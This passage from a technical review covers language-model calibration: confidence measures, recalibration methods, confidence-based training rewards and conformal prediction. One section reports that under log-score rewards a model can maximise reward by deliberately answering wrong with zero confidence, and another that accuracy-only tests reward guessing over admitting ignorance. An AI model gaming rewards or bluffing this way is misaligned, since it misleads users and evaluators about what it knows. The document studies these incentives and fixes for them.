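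### Three ways to read confidence

Studies of a language model's confidence may use token probabilities, agreement among sampled replies, or the confidence the model states in words. These three measures can differ widely on a single math problem. Suppose a model writes a long solution that ends with "so the answer is". It may give the next token, "42", a probability of nearly 100% because the preceding lines derived that number. If the model solves the problem 50 times, only 20 solutions may arrive at 42, an agreement of 40%. If a user asks how sure it is, it may reply "90%".

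Pretraining with log loss directly trains only the token probabilities, so a base model's token probabilities can be calibrated even if other measures of its confidence are not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured several forms of confidence in the same six models, which makes the differences easy to see.

| Confidence read from | ECE, base models | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|
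| Probability of the answer letter | 0.04–0.10 | 0.11–0.42 |
| Probability of "true" for a proposed answer | 0.02–0.19 | 0.11–0.65 |
| Written percentage | 0.17–0.52 | 0.41–0.71 |
| Rating from "very low" to "very high" | 0.27–0.41 | 0.44–0.57 |

The results for base models seem contradictory. They appear well calibrated in the first row but not in the third, and when measured by agreement, they are calibrated if they answer directly but underconfident if they reason first. The word "base" also causes confusion. Ma and colleagues report ECEs above 0.3 for all the "base models" they tested on contest math, but they use the term for models before their own training. The one they trained, Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, had already been post-trained.

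Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that post-trained models' stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities. The table seems to contradict this because its last three rows come from a demanding test. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three out of four proposed answers were wrong. A model that always replied "90%" would have an ECE of 0.65 on this test, even if it was right on 90% of the answers it chose itself.

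*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2's base and chat versions on reworded questions. The base model was already well calibrated on each wording alone, and combining its answers to several wordings barely improved its calibration. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording, so its replies to one phrasing can agree with each other even when a different phrasing would produce another answer.

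Chatbot users normally see only the chatbot's text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users judge its confidence from stated percentages, hedging and refusals, so good token probabilities help users only if the developer builds something that uses those probabilities.

### Confidence in its own answers

Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when they appear to have given it themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and a proposed answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They put the same answer in the assistant's reply in one case and in the user's message in the other.

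All six models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own, with all three ways of asking. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for written percentages and 27 for verbal ratings. Individual differences ranged from less than 2 points for the larger Llama model's percentages to 46 for the larger Qwen model's ratings. The ECE was also higher in every case, by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

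The difference was not justified in this experiment, because both roles presented all four options and so the role carried no information about which was right. In ordinary use, some difference could be justified, because a model gives the answers to which it assigns the highest probability, and its giving an answer is therefore evidence for that answer. The bias may arise because the assistant's replies in post-training data are mostly good, and the model has learned this pattern. It can't be the main cause of overconfidence in the answer letters, since most of that overconfidence remained without the chat format.

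### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of this overconfidence to how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Suppose one model answers 60% of the questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest. Another answers the same 60% correctly, guesses on the others and gets a tenth of those right. The second model ranks higher on accuracy, with 64% against 60%, although it gives false answers to 36% of the questions and the first gives none.

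Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a mediocre reply containing falsehoods. Developers who choose among models by such scores will tend to keep the ones that guess. Kalai and colleagues support this with a proof and their review of the tests, but they didn't measure how much the grading has changed any model. Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on Humanity's Last Exam and found, as one would expect, that agreement among the models' replies was far higher than their accuracy.

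The same incentive applies when the score is a training reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that a reward based only on correctness encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain. A penalty for moving away from the base model weakens this effect for guesses that are very unlikely to be right. If a guess has a 1% chance of being right and "I don't know" gets no reward, a penalty of strength 0.5 limits the rise in the odds of guessing to 2%. With a penalty of 0.01, the odds become 2.7 times as high.

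Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and tell the model the value of $t$. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. (For $t = 0.75$ they give a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) With the one-point penalty, the guessing model in the example drops from 64% to 28%, while the other stays at 60%. Some older versions of the SAT, a US college admission test, also took off points for wrong answers.

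A test with a single threshold $t$ checks only whether the model's confidence is on the correct side of $t$. With $t = 0.5$, a model loses nothing by treating every 60% answer as certain. Testing many thresholds is stricter. Multiplied by $1-t$, the proposed score matches the decision problem from the first section, where adding up the penalties over all thresholds produced the squared loss. A model that answers exactly when it should for every $t$ must therefore have calibrated confidence in its answers.

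*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a simpler change, giving some reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 30%. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

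## Restoring calibration after and during training

If a network is miscalibrated, applying some function to its forecasts would lower its loss. In recalibration, developers look for that function after training and apply it to every later forecast. They need held-out data to fit it, because a network that classifies all of its training images correctly is, if anything, underconfident on those images. A function fitted to them would raise its confidence further.

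### Four ways to relabel forecasts

Histogram binning sorts the held-out forecasts into bins and replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event in its bin. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, every answer with a confidence of 80% to 100% would get a new confidence of 79%. This erases all differences between forecasts in the same bin, so it can make refinement worse.

Isotonic regression chooses its bins from the data. It finds the step function with the lowest squared loss among those that never decrease as the forecast rises. The method sorts the cases by forecast, treats each outcome as its own step, and merges neighboring steps whenever the left one is higher than the right. If the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third merge and the new forecasts are 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are risky because a single contrary outcome makes the log loss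 infinite. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports that this sometimes happened in its tests on 104 yes-or-no datasets.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the network's logit $z$. The new forecast is $\sigma(az+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and the numbers $a$ and $b$ minimize the log loss on the held-out data.

Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature $T$. The developer runs the trained network on the held-out cases, saves the logits $z$, finds the $T$ that minimizes the log loss of the softmax of $z/T$, and divides all later logits by it. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. The log loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and Guo and colleagues report that the search takes a fraction of a second.

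In the earlier two-label classifier, the top logit leads by 8 on every image, but the classifier is right on only 90% of new ones. The best temperature, 3.64, reduces the lead to 2.2 and the confidence from 99.97% to 90%, which lowers the test loss from 0.800 to 0.325.

Dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. Other corrections can change the top answer. With many labels, for example, binning and isotonic regression usually correct each label's probability separately and then rescale the results to sum to 1. Guo and colleagues found that binning methods tended to lower accuracy because they can change the top answer.

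### From 16.5% to 1.3%

Guo and colleagues compared these corrections on the networks whose overconfidence they had reported. The table gives the binned ECE on test data.

| Data and network | Before | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 16.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.9% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
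| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 5.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 1.9% | failed |
| News articles, 3-layer network | 8.0% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 9.1% |

Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many labels by letting each new logit depend on all the old ones. It includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its poor results come from overfitting. With 100 labels it has 10,100 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 held-out images. They also tried vector scaling, which gives each label its own scale, and the fitted scales were nearly identical. So the networks were mainly overconfident across all labels, as one would expect if training had made all the logits too large.

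### What one temperature cannot fix

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues describe a case in which temperature scaling removes the whole calibration error. Suppose that yes and no are equally common, and that the network's logit $t$ follows a bell curve with variance $s^2$ and a mean of $m$ when the answer is yes and $-m$ when it is no. The correct logit is the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves,

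$$\frac{(t+m)^2-(t-m)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2m}{s^2}\,t,$$

which is the network's logit divided by $T = s^2/(2m)$. For the blurred images in the section on altered targets, $m = 2$ and $s^2 = 8$, so a temperature of 2 restores calibration.

If yes is three times as common as no, the correct logit is $\ln 3$ higher than the model's, so a forecast of 50% should be 75%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because a 50% forecast has a logit of 0, and 0 divided by any temperature is still 0. Platt scaling can, because it also adds a constant. On the 104 datasets, adding the constant clearly improved on temperature scaling, and a curved correction did better still when there was enough held-out data.

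A single temperature also can't raise a classifier's confidence for cats while lowering it for dogs, or make the bent correction that the logistic regression on two overlapping groups needed. It adds no information about the inputs, so a network that can't separate easy cases from hard ones still can't afterward. A temperature that works on the original distribution can also make forecasts worse after the distribution shifts.

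### Larger comparisons

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues ranked corrections by how often each achieved a lower Brier score than its competitors. For yes-or-no questions, the best were Platt scaling applied to logits and two close variants. With many labels, the best was structured matrix scaling, which fits as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling but penalizes them according to the number of labels and held-out cases. On image datasets, it beat about 95% of its competitors on average, while uncorrected forecasts beat fewer than 20%. Ordinary matrix scaling was hardly better than scaling with a single temperature. A correction with thousands of parameters can therefore work well if it is kept from overfitting.

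Binning did well on binned ECE but often raised the Brier score because it discarded information. The ECEs in the table from Guo and colleagues don't reflect this loss of information.

Recalibration helped much less on tabular data, such as customer or patient records. For older models on yes-or-no questions, the best corrections beat only about 60% of their competitors, and leaving the model uncorrected beat about half. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) found something similar with 21 classifiers and five corrections. Platt scaling lowered the log loss by 9.75% on average but improved it in only 49.8% of cases. The strongest classifiers seldom benefited, perhaps partly because fitting the correction used some of the data that would otherwise have trained the classifier.

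The two studies had different results for Venn–Abers prediction, a variant of isotonic regression that fits the curve twice for each new case, once for each possible outcome. It produced the largest average reduction in log loss in Manokhin and Grønhaug's study, 14.2%, but in *CalArena* it barely improved on uncorrected forecasts for tabular data. Both results can be right, because an average of log losses gives great weight to a few large improvements, while a count of wins in Brier score ignores their size. Neither study included language models.

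### Refine first, then calibrate

A developer who plans to recalibrate a network should judge it by its loss after recalibration. Suppose a network's held-out loss is 0.32 after 60 epochs (0.30 refinement loss plus 0.02 calibration loss) and 0.40 after 150 epochs (0.25 plus 0.15). Ordinary early stopping keeps the 60-epoch version because its total loss is lower. But recalibration can remove most of the calibration loss, which leaves about 0.30 for the 60-epoch version and 0.25 for the 150-epoch version.

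Calibration error and refinement error often reach their lowest points at different times in training. In the bell-curve example with many inputs, refinement depends only on the direction of the weights, while calibration depends on whether their length suits that direction. Long training can keep improving the direction while making the weights too long. Temperature scaling corrects only the length. Berta and colleagues also show that in logistic regression with many inputs, different penalties on the weights minimize the two errors, so the conflict also occurs outside deep networks.

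One proposal is to fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the version with the lowest held-out loss after that correction. This loss serves as an estimate of refinement. In tests with two kinds of network, each trained ten times on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of house-number images, this rule generally gave a lower final log loss than ordinary early stopping followed by temperature scaling. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases. Results on smaller datasets were noisier. Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy worked less well, because accuracy depends only on each forecast's top answer.

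Mukhoti and colleagues tried the opposite, stopping training at the epoch with the lowest ECE and accepting more mistakes. Calibration is easy to repair later, but improving refinement usually requires more training.

In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) fit the correction without held-out data. They train the network and its correction together, on the same images and with the same log loss, but make the correction learn more slowly. On three image collections, this generally matched or beat fitting the same correction afterward. It worked about as well when the network's own last layer served as the correction. Both parts minimize the same loss on the same data, so the method doesn't change which forecasts have the lowest training loss. A slower last layer may help by delaying the growth of the logits, but this is a guess.

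### Paying a language model for honest confidence

Rewards for right answers make language models overconfident, and a reward can also depend on the confidence a model states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposed having the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and paying it

$$c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

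$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. That maximum is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also gets a higher expected reward by giving the answer that is more likely to be right. The expected reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

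Not every proper score has this second property. The table shows what an honest model earns on average under three rewards.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness and squared score | Correctness and log score | Squared score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

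With the log score, a model whose best answer has a 27% chance of being right scores −0.31 on average if it gives that answer and states 27% confidence. It can score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Answering wrong on purpose gives a higher average score whenever the best answer's chance of being right is below about 65%. With the squared score alone, this is true at every chance below 100%.

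*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* derives a general condition under which answers that are more likely to be right earn more expected reward. Suppose an answer given with confidence $q$ earns $r(q)$ if right and $w(q)$ if wrong, and a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability $p$ of being right. The honest model's expected reward then changes with $p$ at the rate $r(p) - w(p)$, so likelier answers always earn more if a right answer earns more than a wrong one at every stated confidence. For the squared reward, $r(q) - w(q) = 2q$, which is never negative. For the log reward, it is $1+\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is negative when $q$ is below 27%.

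The paper tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer questions about supplied documents after removing two of the documents at random, which made questions harder if the missing documents were relevant. In the second row from the bottom, the squared score counts double, so failing deliberately earns a higher expected reward when the model's chance of answering correctly is below 50%.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
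|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled squared score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and did so proportionally more often on hard questions. With either score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero, but the incentive to answer this way didn't always have that effect. Doubling the squared score hardly changed accuracy on one set of math problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

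### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that even a well-designed combined reward can limit accuracy during training. If confident solutions are right more often than hesitant ones, training an overconfident model to produce fewer confident solutions also makes it produce fewer right ones. The formula $p^2 - (q-p)^2$ shows that the goals of accuracy and calibration agree at the optimum, but training may stop well before reaching it.

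The DCPO method has the model write its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reward for correctness trains only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward trains only the confidence. The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target mixes whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question.

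They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and averaged the results over five tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness and squared score | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards (DCPO) | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came with the combined reward, and separating the rewards mainly helped accuracy. Ma and colleagues emphasize the combined reward's lower accuracy on a 2024 math contest, 32.8% compared with GRPO's 40.0%. But on average its accuracy was only about one point lower, and on three of the five tests it was higher than GRPO's. The GRPO model did reach 60.4% accuracy when its confidence came from token probabilities, so asking it to state a confidence may itself have lowered its accuracy.

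For a single right-or-wrong outcome, the absolute difference is an improper loss that pushes forecasts toward certainty, as the first section showed. The share of right answers avoids this problem because it is close to the true chance. Yet when Ma and colleagues removed the share from the target, the ECE rose only to 0.138, though accuracy fell by 2 points. When they removed the single outcome instead, the ECE rose to 0.209. The theory of proper scores doesn't explain this result. Training lasted only about 120 steps, so it may have ended before the improper reward could make calibration much worse.

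They also left the GRPO model unchanged and trained a small separate network to predict from the model's token probabilities whether each answer was right. This lowered the ECE only to 0.271.

### Fine-tuning for calibration

A single temperature rarely calibrates a language model on every kind of question. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the calibration of four preference-trained models on multiple-choice exams, using only a general set of questions and answers. The table gives the ECE on the exams.

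| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna, 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* introduced calibration-aware fine-tuning, which adds a calibration objective to fine-tuning. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it made two of the four models clearly worse. Their own method, CALM, trains the model on log loss while adjusting a scale and a shift for every token in the vocabulary. These adjustments are chosen to make the model's forecasts on held-out text less concentrated.

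Spreading out the forecasts helps only while a model is overconfident, and the objective doesn't indicate when confidence matches accuracy. Jin and colleagues chose each method's settings by looking for a low ECE, which provides some of that information. Mistral's improvement also came with a drop in accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs.

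When exam questions were available for fitting, a single temperature calibrated three of the four models better than any fine-tuning method did, with ECEs between 0.022 and 0.059. Calibration-aware fine-tuning raised accuracy but left the ECE near 0.24 on all four. Overfitting may be part of the reason, since all the fine-tuning methods made five passes over the 2,000 training questions. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, plain fine-tuning on log loss had worked well on tasks like those in training.

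### Learning to match a known distribution

Some requests, such as "pick a random number from 1 to 10", have no single right answer, but each possible answer has a correct probability. Language models match these probabilities poorly and tend to repeat a few answers. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on requests for random numbers from 24 families of distributions, such as the bell curve.

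The experiments compared two kinds of training. The first gives the model the exact probability of every possible next token. For example, suppose the model is asked for a whole number from 8 to 12, with all five equally likely, and each digit is a token. The first token should be "1" with probability 60% and "8" or "9" with probability 20% each. After "1", the tokens "0", "1" and "2" should be equally likely. The second method draws numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them with ordinary log loss, which on average is lowest at the same probabilities. The second method used about ten times as many training steps in the main experiment, but the two performed about the same when trained for equal numbers of steps.

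Both training methods reduced the distance between the models' samples and the requested distributions by a median factor of two to four, including on 12 families that were not in the training data. Changing the sampling temperature of the original models didn't achieve this, because no temperature gave both valid numbers and the right spread. The training also affected answers to ordinary requests. When asked 100 times for things like a random city or animal, Qwen3-14B gave distinct answers 11% of the time before training and 49% of the time after training on exact probabilities. The main drawback was that scores on grade-school math problems fell substantially on average, perhaps because the models had practiced giving short answers without reasoning.

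Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean matching a distribution that the request specifies or implies. Their models learned to spread their answers when asked to. They didn't test whether the models also became better at judging when a factual answer is likely to be wrong.

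## Conformal prediction as an alternative that needs no calibrated model

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%, called the coverage. Unlike recalibration, it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and it works with any model, however miscalibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits the statistician Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with developing the method over several decades.

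### From scores to a set

Split conformal prediction, the version most used in practice, starts from a trained model and $n$ held-out cases with known labels. The developer chooses a score that measures how badly the model fits a label. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the label, so a true label with a probability of 70% scores 0.30. The developer computes this score for the true label of every held-out case and sorts the results from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score in position

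$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, $k$ is $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the sets contain every label with a probability of at least 15%. If a model gives four possible diagnoses probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two. If it gives the first 97%, the set contains only that one, and if it gives all four between 20% and 30%, the set contains them all.

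The held-out cases must be separate from the training data, because overfitting would make the cutoff too strict for new cases. With a 90% target, the method also needs at least nine held-out cases, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the sets must contain every label. Another version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data both to train the model and to set the cutoff, but it retrains the model for every possible label of every new case, which is impractical for a large network.

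### Why the coverage is 90%

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the held-out cases and the new case is equally likely. This is true, for example, if all the cases are drawn independently from the same population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives several forms of the proof, which is a counting argument.

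Suppose the 99 held-out scores and the score of the new case's true label are all different. Because the order of the cases carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is below the 90th smallest held-out score. This happens when at most 89 held-out scores are below it, so its rank is 90 or lower. The coverage is therefore exactly 90%.

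With other numbers of held-out cases, rounding up can raise the coverage slightly. If there are no ties, then

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \text{coverage} = \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which for $n = 99$ puts the coverage between 90% and 91%. Ties can only raise it. Nothing in the argument depends on the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are meaningless.

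This coverage is an average over all the held-out sets that the developer might have drawn. One particular set can be lucky or unlucky. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, the coverage that results from a random set of 99 follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a variance of

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2} = \frac{0.09}{101},$$

so its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. There is a 6% chance that the coverage on future cases will be below 85%. With 999 held-out cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

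A developer who wants more assurance can use a higher cutoff. With the 90th smallest of 99 scores, coverage on future cases has a 46% chance of being below 90%. With the 95th smallest, the chance is only 2.5%, but the sets are larger.

### What a poor model costs

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) measured calibration and conformal sets on the same exam questions. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais, an Arabic-focused model built on Llama 2. The table gives results for sets with 90% target coverage, built from the models' original probabilities.

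| Model and questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Coverage | Share of options in the set | Sets with one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 95% | 90.5% | 63% | 30% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 92% | 90.2% | 77% | 13% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 61% | 90.2% | 84% | 6% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 62% | 90.1% | 87% | 2% |

All four models and question sets met the coverage target despite heavy overconfidence, but less accurate models had larger prediction sets. Randomly chosen sets would have to include 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so the sets from Jais are almost uninformative. (The English and Arabic questions come from different exams, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of language.) Sets can also be large for more accurate models. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025), the sets from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to include an average of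 2.4 of the four options to reach 95% coverage on MMLU.

Better calibration did little to shrink the sets. Temperature scaling lowered Qwen's ECE on the English questions from 0.388 to 0.068, but the average set still had 2.51 options. With only two labels, temperature scaling can't change the sets, because a label's score depends only on how far its logit is above the other one, and dividing all these differences by the same number keeps them in the same order. With four options, the order of scores from different questions can change somewhat, and Qwen produced fewer sets with one option and fewer with all four. After scaling, Jais had an ECE of 0.042 in both languages, mostly because its confidence was close to chance on nearly every question. Small sets require a model that separates likely answers from unlikely ones, which is closer to refinement than to calibration.

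For other scores, the temperature can matter more. In adaptive methods, the score is the sum of the probabilities from the most probable label down to the true one. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found that temperature scaling made the coverage of these methods more even across labels but made their sets larger. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) used a score based on the highest probability and each label's rank. With that score, the temperature that gave the lowest ECE also gave the smallest sets.

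### When one guarantee yields the other

Conformal prediction is unnecessary if the classifier is fully calibrated. One can build a prediction set by adding labels, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities sum to at least 90%. Among cases with the same list of probabilities, the set then contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is stronger than the conformal one, which holds only on average over all cases. But it fails if the classifier is overconfident. Qwen had a confidence above 99% on 69% of the English questions. For these, the set would contain only Qwen's top option, which was right only 66% of the time.

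A conformal set doesn't provide the probabilities that a calibrated model would. A set with two diagnoses doesn't indicate which is more likely, and a set with one diagnosis isn't necessarily right 90% of the time, because the 90% is an average over all cases, including those with larger sets.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, worked out when one kind of guarantee implies another for yes-or-no questions, using confidence intervals for the frequency of the event among cases with the same forecast. They showed that approximate calibration is nearly equivalent to having narrow intervals of this kind. If a forecast is within 5 points of that frequency 90% of the time, then an interval extending 5 points either side of the forecast contains the frequency 90% of the time. Conversely, given intervals that contain the frequency 90% of the time and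 are never more than 10 points wide, replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its interval puts it within 5 points of the frequency at least as often.

Suppose a network's forecasts never repeat, and a method produces intervals that contain the frequency 90% of the time for every possible distribution of the data. Gupta and colleagues prove that these intervals must also be prediction sets, containing the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. As in Chatterjee and Barber's bound on estimating ECE, the developer can't tell from the sample whether the outcomes are coin flips or are determined erratically by the forecast. If the forecast determines the outcome, the frequency is 0 or 1, so the intervals must extend to that value. They must extend as far for coin flips, even though an interval containing only 50% would be correct. For some distribution, their average width is at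 least 0.4, however much data the developer collects.

Platt scaling and temperature scaling therefore cannot guarantee calibration for every distribution. They never map two different forecasts to the same value, so the difficulty remains after the correction. If the guarantee must hold with 90% probability, its upper bound on the error can never be below 20 percentage points. A tighter bound requires assuming that the reliability curve is less erratic.

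Histogram binning avoids the problem because it gives many cases the same forecast. If there are $B$ bins with at least $N$ held-out cases each, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every new forecast is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N}} + \frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N}$$

of the true frequency in its bin, where $V$ is the variance of the outcomes and is at most 1/4. With ten bins, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 cases per bin, this is about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 cases per bin, it is about 2. By comparison, conformal prediction can guarantee 90% coverage with nine held-out cases. Its claim concerns outcomes, which the held-out data contain, while calibration concerns frequencies, which one has to estimate from many outcomes.

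### Coverage for some and not for others

Coverage of 90% overall can mean 100% coverage on four fifths of the cases and 50% on the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Each patient would prefer a guarantee that applies to patients like them.

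If exact inputs never repeat, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) traces this result to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. To prove it, suppose a method has this guarantee for every distribution, and pick any input $x$ and any label $y$. Change the population so that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, a case is $x$ with the label $y$. In the new population, $x$ always has the label $y$, so the method's set for $x$ must contain $y$ at least 90% of the time.

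But a sample of $n$ cases from the new population has a probability of at most $n\varepsilon$ of containing any added cases. Otherwise it looks like a sample from the original population. In the original population, the set for $x$ must therefore contain $y$ with a probability of at least $0.9 - n\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, this probability is at least 90%. The argument works for every label, however absurd. The method is then no more informative than one that outputs the set of all labels 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise.

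A natural compromise is to require coverage only for groups that make up at least a certain share of the population. For example, 99.5% coverage overall guarantees 95% coverage for every group with at least 10% of the patients, because even if all the misses are in one such group, they are at most 5% of its patients. The resulting sets are usually very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that for numerical predictions no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

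The guarantee becomes practical if the developer chooses the groups in advance. The developer then computes a separate cutoff for each group from its own held-out cases, which gives every group 90% coverage. This takes more data, because each group needs 99 held-out cases for its coverage to vary by only 3 points, and a group with fewer than nine gets sets that contain every label. The developer can also treat the true labels as groups, which would protect the patients with the rare disease, but any label with fewer than nine held-out cases then appears in every set.

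Another repair is to give more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new one. Adding these weights alone breaks the overall coverage guarantee, so Angelopoulos and colleagues describe ways to restore it. One is to choose a random point near the new input and center the weights there. This guarantees coverage on average over inputs near that point, which is close to what a patient wants. But the more local the weights are, the fewer cases effectively determine the cutoff.

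### When new cases come from elsewhere

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability and can also make a calibrated classifier overconfident. In the hospital example, if patients with the rare disease rise from one fifth of patients to half, overall coverage drops from 90% to 75%.

If only the mix of inputs changes, and the true probability for each input stays the same, reweighting can restore the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each held-out score by how much more common its input is in the new population than in the old one. A patient of a kind that has become three times as common counts three times as much when the developer computes the cutoff. The guarantee requires knowing this ratio for every input. In practice, developers have to estimate it from unlabeled new cases, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. A few heavily weighted cases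 can also largely determine the cutoff.

The weights don't help if the labels for the same inputs change in an unknown way. A developer can still give recent cases more weight, on the assumption that they resemble the next one more closely. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is then at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the fixed weight of case $i$, and $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of the data changes if that case and the new one trade places. If every $d_i$ is 0.05, coverage falls from 90% to no less than about 85%. But nobody usually knows the $d_i$, so this explains which cases to trust more without giving a number to rely on.

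### Sets of free-form answers

For questions with lettered options, conformal prediction can consider every possible answer. For free-form questions, it has to choose from the answers the model samples, which may not include a correct one. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, measured how often this happens with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Under their strictest rule for accepting an answer, five samples contained no acceptable answer for 13.5% of the questions, and 20 samples contained none for 7.6%. Under a looser rule, the rates were 4.9% and 2.4%.

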